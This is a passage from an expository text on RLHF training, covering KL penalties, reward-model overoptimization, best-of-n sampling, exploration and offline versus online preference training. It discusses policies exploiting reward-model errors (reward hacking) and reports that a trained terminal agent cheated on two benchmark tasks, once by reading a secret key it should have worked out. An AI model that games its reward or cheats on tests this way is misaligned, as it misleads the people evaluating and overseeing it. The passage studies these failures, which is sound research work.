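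The same formula can be used to estimate how much new labels help. If the developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the final gain increases by $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.48 to 3.53. This is a calculated estimate, not an experimental result, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Wolf and colleagues found diminishing returns after the third round, which suggests that the estimate is too optimistic.

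A gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could make the results misleading. Lambert describes a check that Bai and colleagues (2022) ran using real human labels. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. But two reward models trained on the same labelers' choices share those labelers' mistakes, so this check can miss errors that a user would notice.

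### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no RL. The SFT model writes $n$ answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The resulting distribution has a known distance from the SFT model. If an answer scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the SFT model's answers, selection makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. The log-ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over the selected answers, so

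$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bo}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 1.4 for the best of 10, and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The formula assumes that no two answers tie, and the true value is lower when they do. In the three-answer example, the best of 1,000 is almost always the list with plans, so the KL divergence from the SFT model is 4.6 nats.

The gold score for best-of-$n$ followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with its own fitted constants. The team chose this form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

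RL reached a far higher KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and it overoptimized only at a higher KL. The KL is therefore a good guide to how far optimization has gone within one method, but it can't be used to compare methods. One reason is that some changes increase the KL without affecting quality. If the SFT model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and the policy opens all of them that way, the KL is at least 4.6 nats, although the advice may be no better or worse. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, and RL reached the higher peak.

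### The penalty as early stopping

All these RL runs had a KL coefficient of zero, except for one set in which Gao and colleagues varied it, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A higher coefficient made the run settle at a smaller KL from the SFT model, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL would have worked equally well. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

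This makes sense if the penalty pushes the policy to gain the most reward per nat of KL. The penalty doesn't distinguish real improvements from exploiting errors in the reward model, so it favors whichever needs the smaller change to the policy. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, which contradicts this experiment, but cites no measurement. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They were also puzzled that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, even though both slow the policy's movement.

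The InstructGPT sweep would also make sense if the KL penalty acts like early stopping. If all the runs are about equally long, a policy trained with a coefficient of 0 can go past the peak, one trained with a coefficient of 2 stays near the start, and one trained with a value in between ends near the peak. The best coefficient would then depend on the length of the run and the quality of the reward model, so 0.02 is not a safe value in general. Stopping early also takes work, because someone has to find the peak, and the reward model's score doesn't show where it is.

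### Rare answers with enormous errors

A small KL guarantees real quality only if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL while being no better than the SFT model.

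Suppose the probability that the reward model overrates an answer by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$. The SFT model then writes an answer overrated by more than 100,000 points once in ten billion tries. Now let the policy write such answers once in 10,000 tries and otherwise behave exactly like the SFT model. They add at least 10 points to its average reward, but the KL is only

$$0.0001 \ln \frac{0.0001}{0.0000000001} + 0.9999 \ln \frac{0.9999}{0.9999999999} \approx 0.0013 \text{ nats}.$$

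Even at a coefficient of 100, the penalty would be 0.13 points. The reward and the KL would both look excellent, although 9,999 answers in 10,000 would be the same as before. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points from them would take a KL of at least 50 nats.

The proof also shows that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. Kwa and colleagues searched existing reward models for extreme scores, and the results were consistent with light tails. A real reward model also can't have infinite expected scores, because there are only finitely many answers of a given length. But a few strings with extremely high scores could have much the same effect if the policy found them. The independence assumption is also doubtful. For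 the reward model that gives half a point per idea, both the error and the true quality depend on the length of the list.

### Does a more cautious start help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, question whether keeping a model close to a reference model early in training makes later RL safer. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO on a general preference dataset, setting DPO's $\beta$, which plays the same role as the KL coefficient, to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then ran RL on grade-school mathematics, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true accuracy separately.

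Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward had grown more than the accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the most cautious start doing worst. They say this is because a high $\beta$ makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves RL fewer ways to improve and pushes it towards answers the reward models misjudge.

The evidence for this is weak. The experiment tested only three settings, and the KL penalty during RL also increased with $\beta$, so it can't separate the effect of a cautious start from the effect of a stronger penalty later. The three models' answers were almost equally varied, with entropy between 0.81 and 0.82. Contrary to the paper's conclusion that caution pushes answers away from the reward models' training data, the most cautious model's answers were closer to that data than the other two models' answers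 were.

The theory doesn't help either, because the paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, while its appendix derives the opposite, and neither is true in general. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy's entropy is close to zero at $\beta = 0.1$, rises to 0.97 at $\beta = 1$, and falls to 0.65 when $\beta$ is so large that the policy equals the SFT model. The result is a reason to test the assumption that early caution makes later RL safer, but it doesn't show that early caution makes later RL less safe.

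### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many developers have removed the KL penalty for tasks with verifiable rewards. Yu and colleagues (2025) did so in *DAPO*, an open recipe for mathematical reasoning. They argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas a model learning to reason at length has to move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary. *GLM-5* drops the penalty from reasoning RL "to accelerate RL improvement". According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training, the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

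The most informative case is *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The team trained Qwen models with a KL coefficient of zero. Lambert, a co-author, reports that they also tried a small penalty, which made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

Training without the KL penalty was hard to keep stable, and runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues stabilized it by using DPPO, which masks tokens when the policy has moved too far from the model that sampled them, computing the model's final layer at higher precision, and sampling 32 answers per task instead of 8. Reducing faults in the agents' sandboxes could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000. Lambert adds that the instabilities grew when a task took more than 10 turns and were absent below 5. He concludes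 that in long agentic tasks, drift from the sampling model now causes more trouble than drift from the starting model. A penalty for moving away from the starting model only indirectly limits drift from the sampling model.

Training without the penalty didn't visibly damage abilities outside the training tasks. The nine-billion-parameter model, with access to a terminal, improved from 46.2% to 55.3% on a benchmark of software bugs and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics. Both benchmarks are fairly close to the training tasks, though, and the results don't show how the model's conversation or creative writing changed.

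Removing the penalty doesn't always work, even when rewards come from automatic checks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on spatial questions about videos collapsed easily without the penalty, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. Ma and colleagues' programming runs also collapsed without a constraint. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept a KL term but reports that the best strength varied by subject, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

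### Learned rewards are a different case

The first reason for the penalty mostly disappears when the reward comes from an automatic check. If RL makes a policy's proofs longer and stranger, the checker can still compare the final answer with the right one, whereas a reward model would have to score longer and stranger career advice of a kind that no labeler compared. Success without a penalty in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that preference training can do without one.

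Some verifiable rewards are less reliable than others. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their 14,601 training tasks. It classed 76% as having tests too weak to check the whole result, and another 11% as revealing the answer or the tests. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks, and training on the repaired set raised the model's score on one terminal benchmark to 65.6%, compared with 59.8% before the repairs. The trained model still cheated in two benchmark tasks, in one case by reading a secret key that it was supposed to work out. Weak tests are much like a bad reward model, and Ivison and colleagues responded by improving the reward instead of restraining the policy.

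In 2024, a modest fixed penalty was standard practice for learned rewards. *REBEL* (2024) used a coefficient of 0.05 for every method in its summarization experiments, including PPO. It also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any answer that exceeded the length limit, which directly blocks one well-known error. According to Lambert's 2026 account, Open-instruct, the training library that the TMAX recipe extends, still has a fixed coefficient of 0.05. But TMAX itself sets the coefficient to zero, so a library's value is weak evidence of what developers use for a particular reward.

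The GLM-5 report specifies removing the KL term for reasoning RL but gives no KL setting for the general stage that follows reasoning and agentic RL, so it doesn't show that preference training works without a penalty. The general stage covers factual accuracy, writing, translation and emotional tone, and the developers put much of their effort into its reward. They combine fixed rules, conventional reward models and language models that write out an evaluation. According to the report, conventional reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, while written evaluations are harder to exploit but noisier. The developers also use answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose.

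GLM-5's final training stage restores abilities that earlier stages had eroded. The policy writes answers to prompts from those stages, and the saved model from the relevant stage acts as a teacher. In place of a reward, each token receives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This is the token-level KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 and no task reward, measured from a teacher instead of the SFT model. The developers had removed the penalty for moving away from a fixed model so that the policy could learn faster. They added it back at the end, measured from the best model from each stage.

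## How closeness to the SFT model limits exploration

A policy is unlikely to learn a good answer that the SFT model rarely produces. The policy starts as the SFT model and learns only from answers it samples, so it rarely gets a chance to learn from this one. The KL penalty also reduces the policy's reward if it starts giving the answer much more often than the SFT model does. Removing the penalty would let the policy move further from the SFT model, but it would still rarely sample the answer in the first place.

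### An answer with a probability of one in a million

Suppose the SFT model responds to the career prompt with an excellent but unusual plan once in a million tries. Noukhovitch and colleagues used about 130,000 answers in each of the runs where they measured the harm from delay. If the policy wrote the plan at the same rate as the SFT model, a run of that length on this prompt alone would have a 12% chance of producing it.

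Making the plan half of all outputs gives a KL divergence from the SFT model of

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.000001} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.999999} \approx 6.2 \text{ nats}.$$

Under the optimal policy, the plan makes up half of all outputs when its reward is $\beta \ln 999{,}999 \approx 13.8\beta$ higher than that of the other answers. The required gap is 0.28 points at $\beta = 0.02$ and 2.8 points at $\beta = 0.2$. If the reward model's scores match people's preferences, a 0.28-point gap means that 57% of people prefer the plan to the usual answer, and a 2.8-point gap means that 94% do.

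The search time grows in proportion to the answer's rarity, while the required reward grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. If the SFT model writes a plan once in a trillion tries instead of once in a million, the search takes a million times longer, but the required advantage only doubles, to 27.6$\beta$. At the small coefficients that worked best for InstructGPT, the search is therefore the much bigger obstacle. Even at $\beta = 0$, finding the one-in-a-million plan still takes a million samples.

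Changing the type of penalty doesn't shorten the search either. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the reverse KL confines a policy to what the reference model can already produce, and proposes using the forward KL with a reference model reweighted by reward. A policy that writes the plan half the time has a forward KL of only 0.69 nats, about a ninth of its reverse KL. But the reverse KL only discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model, and the policy has to find the plan before the size of either penalty matters.

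### Reaching a rare answer in stages

Rewarding partial improvements can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the plan is rare because it combines three features: a question about what went wrong in the last job, a budget, and a draft email to a former colleague. Each appears independently in one answer in a hundred. If the reward model gives points only for the complete plan, the search takes about a million samples. If it gives points for each feature, training can find one within about a hundred samples and make it common, then do the same for the next. In the ideal case, the whole search takes about 300 samples.

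Learning the features in stages doesn't reduce the total advantage the full plan needs. Each feature needs an advantage of 4.6$\beta$ to appear in half the answers, and the three add up to the same 13.8$\beta$. A heavy penalty can also limit how common each feature becomes. If each feature earns 0.3 points, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.02$ includes all three almost every time. At $\beta = 0.2$, each feature appears in only 4.3% of answers and the full plan in about one in 12,000, which is still 80 times as often as in the SFT model.

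Learned rewards have an advantage here because a reward model gives a graded score, while many automatic checks only pass or fail an answer. Some developers therefore build partial credit into their checks. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed instead of requiring them to pass every test.

A learner must also be able to recognize partial progress. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with a combination lock that needs ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time. A wrong choice sends the learner back to the start. A small neural network given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. Another network, given only its past choices, had not reached the end after 800,000 steps because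 each history looked like a new situation.

Language models usually work from the full history, so Yuan and Xie used verifiable rewards to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, with and without a description of the current state. The description raised the success rate from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. Some of the gain probably comes from making each move easier to choose rather than from better exploration. Also, a conversation about careers has no such compact state.

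### Exploration bonuses and greedy sampling

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard remedy for rare good actions, which is to reward the learner for trying things it is uncertain about. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, argue that RLHF needs something similar. They analyze online DPO and prove that it can fail even when there are only two possible answers. For $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which every policy trained on up to

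$$T = \tfrac{1}{2} \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

comparisons has a fixed chance of staying at least 0.125 points below the best penalized reward. This limit is 259 comparisons at $\beta = 0.02$, about 134,000 at 0.01 and 36 billion at 0.005. The failure occurs because the reference model hardly ever writes the better answer, and it occurs although every sample is on-policy. Training on the current policy's samples and exploring are therefore different things.

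Their algorithm, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. First, it draws only one answer in each comparison from the current policy and the other from the reference model, because at small $\beta$, two answers from the current policy can leave too much unexplored even when the reference model covers the good answers well. Second, it adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, which leaves more probability for unusual ones unless the preference data disfavor them.

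The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverability, not on how often the reference model writes the good answer. Coverability measures how well the best sampling distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might write. With two possible answers, it is at most 2, because a developer could sample each half the time. But if the excellent career plan could be any one of a million equally unlikely answers, coverability could be about a million, and the bonus wouldn't help much. Xie and colleagues also report a small experiment in which XPO used much less preference data to match other versions of DPO.

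Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm has no exploration bonus. In each round, it fits a reward function to the comparisons so far, adopts the optimal policy for that function, and collects a comparison between an answer from this policy and one from the reference model. They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. The proof relies on the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the optimal policy's probability of any answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's. The reference model's answers therefore cover everything the optimal policy would write.

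The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues hold $\beta$ constant, while Xie and colleagues study what happens as it becomes small. The greedy guarantee contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, 148 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose the one-in-a-million plan earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy writes the plan in only 0.015% of its answers, so a learner that never finds it loses 0.00003 points. At $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy writes the plan every time, and a learner that never finds it loses 0.72 points. Greedy sampling is enough under a heavy penalty because the optimal policy then hardly uses rare answers. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at $\beta = 1$ with six possible answers, where a bonus lowered the shortfall only slightly.

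Both proofs assume that the class of models under consideration contains the right one. Xie and colleagues also assume that the training code can find the best policy for their loss, which they expect to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks. Yuan and Xie cite a result by Foster and colleagues that explains why this matters. In hard cases, the number of samples an algorithm must generate to get near the optimum is at least proportional to

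$$\min\!\left\{\max_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},\ \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For the plan at $\beta = 0.02$, the smaller of the two is a million. An exploration bonus can thus save human judgements, but it can't always save the computing time needed to find the answer.

### Does RL reach answers the starting model could not?

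The largest body of evidence on this comes from training with verifiable rewards, where a program can check thousands of answers to one problem. Researchers measure pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems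 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 if it concentrates on problems the model already solves fairly often. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If RL raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 61%.

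Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and doesn't add new ones. On a competition test, the starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They also checked that the starting models weren't just guessing. Of 25 grade-school problems that one starting model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning.

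The KL penalty can't explain these results, because the starting models also overtook the trained ones without it. For all six RL algorithms tested without the penalty, pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. The trained models therefore still couldn't reliably solve most of the problems that the starting model solved occasionally. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 made no clear difference to pass@1 but lowered pass@128 substantially. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 raised pass@$k$ slightly, which is consistent with search being the main obstacle.

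However, pass@256 can't show whether an answer was out of reach. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has a 0.03% chance of solving it within 256, so it would almost always get the same result as a model that can never solve it. If RL raised that rate a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, the chance would still be only 2.5%. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would form a correct solution. Their results describe what a model can find in a realistic number of attempts, and RL is limited to a realistic number of attempts too.

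### Prolonged training and reference resets

*ProRL* (2025), an NVIDIA paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, argues the opposing view that RL does expand what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the NVIDIA researchers concluded that ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference model outweighs the reward. They therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.

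*Scaling Up RL* describes a long run with this recipe. The team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by training on a stronger model's answers. They trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with verifiable rewards. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, and the team reset the reference model when scores fell or stopped rising. Average scores rose by about 15 points on mathematics, 14 on code and 55 on logic puzzles.

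These gains don't settle the dispute, because they are in single-attempt scores, which Yue and colleagues agree RL improves. Some of the gain on puzzles also came from correcting the answer format. The starting model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in the wrong kind of tag, which training easily fixed. The trained model often made no real progress on several harder kinds of puzzle, and the team suggests that the model may first need examples to imitate.

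The run does suggest that a fixed reference model can hinder training. When the team continued the first stage of training, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. But each reset also restarted the optimizer, and some came with new data or changed rewards, so the effect of the reference model alone is unclear. At $\beta = 0.0001$, even the one-in-a-million plan would need an advantage of only 0.0014 points, so the intended penalty is tiny. The problem may instead come from the estimator, because the team put $k_3$ in the loss, where it can produce extremely large gradients on tokens whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero.

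In theory, resetting the reference model amounts to lowering $\beta$. If each round of training reaches its optimum, then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta},$$

and after $i$ rounds the policy is the one that a coefficient of $\beta/i$ would have produced from the start. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ lower the advantage that the rare plan needs from 2.8 points to 0.28.

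In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward to test whether resets do more than this. On TL;DR summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no value of $\beta$ with a fixed reference model did as well. Resets also raised the win rates of two of the three other models by 8 and 16 points, but made no difference to the strongest. Ackermann and colleagues propose that training for longer in each round leads the policy to regions where small changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. On chatbot instructions, resets were about as good as an ordinary penalty for two model sizes but worse for the third (49.2% against 52.8%).

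Their own method penalizes large gradients instead of distance from the SFT model, and it won 59.2% of comparisons in that last case. This suggests that a developer can guard against a flawed reward without keeping the policy close to the SFT model. None of these experiments measured whether the policies found answers new to the SFT model. Such answers are also the hardest to trust when the reward is learned, because labelers probably never compared anything like them.

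### Newer evidence on the search

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search obstacle appears in GRPO. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. With 16 answers per problem, this happens 85% of the time for a problem the policy solves in 1% of attempts. If the loss includes a KL term, only that term still acts on the policy, pulling it back towards the reference model.

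To address this, they ran three rounds of training. In each round, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The result supports Yue and colleagues' account of ordinary RL and their finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model solves. However, two of the tests have only 30 problems each, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. Some of the gain could therefore come from more varied guessing.

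The reference-model corrections that Ma and colleagues used in place of a KL penalty may work for a similar reason. Adding them to DAPO improved average scores on four programming tests by 31% in relative terms. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the gain can't have come from loosening one. The corrections probably helped by showing the policy better answers than its own.

The starting model's success rate doesn't fully determine what RL can achieve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two checkpoints from the training of OLMo, an open model, that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from the first checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the second 55%. The second checkpoint may have had more of the component skills, which RL could then combine in stages.

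Mao and colleagues also found that random rewards can help. They trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one improved from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one went from 2.5% to 9.5%. The average gains over 16 runs were only 4.5 and 0.6 points. Since random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, the later checkpoint must already have had most of the ability it gained. This is further evidence that RL often brings out abilities the model already has, and it shows that accuracy before training can greatly understate those abilities.

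### Loss of variety under binary rewards

RL can also make a policy stop giving good answers it used to give. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this to rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of attempts, by geometry in 9% and by trial and error in 1%, and fails in the remaining 70%. Always using algebra earns an average reward of 1, but so does any mixture of the three methods, so the reward alone gives no reason to keep more than one.

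Training without a penalty tends to favour the most common method. If each answer has its own parameter, the expected update to a correct answer is proportional to its current probability. Algebra therefore gets an update more than twice as large as geometry's, and its lead grows even though both earn the same reward.

The KL penalty breaks the tie. All correct answers have the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions, and $\beta$ only controls how often the policy is right:

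| $\beta$ | Wrong | Algebra | Geometry | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. In theory, a weak penalty therefore preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers, but setting $\beta$ to exactly zero removes that protection.

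Real models can't match the filtered model exactly, and Dymetman argues that this makes a weak penalty fragile. For example, one policy might always use algebra and never fail, while another keeps all three methods in proportion but fails 1% of the time. The varied policy is 0.47 nats closer to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.2$, this reduces its penalty by 0.094 points, far more than the 0.01 points it loses through errors. Below $\beta \approx 0.021$, the reduction is less than 0.01 points, so the algebra-only policy scores higher. Although lowering $\beta$ moves the ideal target closer to the filtered model, it can therefore move the best policy that training can reach towards a single method.

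Dymetman suggests training the policy directly toward the filtered model with a different divergence. The reverse KL is unsuitable because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer some probability. The forward KL from the filtered model is finite, and it heavily penalizes a policy for dropping a correct method.

This account may explain why pass@256 falls during RL, since a problem the policy can solve only by trial and error becomes unsolvable once the policy stops varying its attempts. It doesn't explain why Yue and colleagues' small KL penalty lowered pass@128, because a coefficient of 0.001 should protect variety slightly or not at all. Less varied output is also only part of the reason RL-trained models solve fewer problems at large $k$. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the starting model's,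 it still solved fewer problems than the starting model at large $k$.

Learned reward models seldom give two responses exactly the same score, so even the optimal policy loses variety as $\beta$ falls. If the reward model scores one career plan 0.1 points above another that the SFT model writes equally often, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring plan 1.6 times as often as the other at $\beta = 0.2$, and 148 times as often at $\beta = 0.02$.

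## Whether RL on fresh samples beats supervised and offline training

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's PPO models to its SFT models, but PPO differed from SFT in several ways. It used people's comparisons as well as their demonstrations, it made bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely, and it trained on answers the policy had just generated. Only the last of these requires sampling from the policy, so experiments can hold the human data constant and measure how much fresh samples add.

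### Exposure bias

During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but when it answers a user, it has to continue from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is the reason one early mistake tends to lead to others. Repetition is a common symptom, since each repeat of a phrase can make another repeat more likely.

The $T^2\epsilon$ and $T\epsilon$ bounds describe how much damage this can do. Suppose a model gets a token wrong with probability $\epsilon$ while its text still resembles the demonstrations, and in the worst case gets every token wrong after its first mistake. The probability that it has gone wrong by token $t$ is $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, which is at most $t\epsilon$. The expected number of wrong tokens is therefore

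$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big] \le \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For 300 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the sum is 41, compared with $T\epsilon = 0.3$ for a model that has learned from an expert's corrections to recover after each mistake.

Language models often return to sensible text after a mistake, so they are rarely as fragile as the worst case. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also questions whether the argument about recovery applies to language models, since they can't delete what they have written. But a model can still recover to some extent by writing that its last sentence was wrong and continuing differently.

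### Is RLHF mostly repairing SFT?

RLHF could improve on SFT by repairing exposure bias, or by producing better answers than the demonstrations. Beating the demonstrations requires an accurate reward model and demonstrations that leave room for improvement. Both conditions are doubtful, because policies exploit reward models' errors and developers put a lot of work into collecting good demonstrations. Much of the gain may therefore come from repairing exposure bias.

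The main evidence for this argument is a plot of reward-model scores in the Llama 2 report. The model that Meta fine-tuned on its annotators' answers scored nearly as high as the RLHF versions and far higher than a weaker baseline. On this reading, SFT nearly matched the quality of the final model, and RL added little beyond making the model more reliable on its own text.

The plot can't support that conclusion. The scores come from a reward model, not people, and RLHF trains the policy to raise such scores. Similar distributions can also hide a consistent improvement. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points and RLHF raises every answer's score by 1 point, the two distributions overlap by 80%. The reward model still predicts that 73% of people would prefer the RLHF answer to any given prompt. Even if the improvement were small, the plot wouldn't show whether it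 came from fewer compounding mistakes or from better advice.

### Training on stored comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a better test possible, because it learns from comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the reward model's loss cancels the prompt term, since both answers share a prompt, and leaves

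$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The policy thus acts as its own reward model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.63 whether the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, or the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. In the second case, the lost probability goes to answers that may not be in the dataset.

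*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares offline DPO with an online version on TL;DR summaries. For the online version, the team sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy that training would start from. A reward model trained on the same stored comparisons ranked them, and DPO learned from the best and the worst. The loss and the other settings stayed the same. GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries:

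| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

From the same starting point, offline DPO achieved about four fifths of online DPO's gain over SFT, so most of the improvement needed comparisons but no new samples. Reducing exposure bias could still account for more than a fifth of the gain, because stored comparisons can include model-written text, and offline DPO may correct some of the bias by learning from it.

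### Online and offline training at the same distance

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training at equal KL from the SFT model. It used four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A model with 11 billion parameters labeled the training pairs and judged the results in place of human raters. The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Offline training used the stored pairs directly. Online training sampled new pairs from the current policy and labeled them with a preference model trained on the stored pairs.

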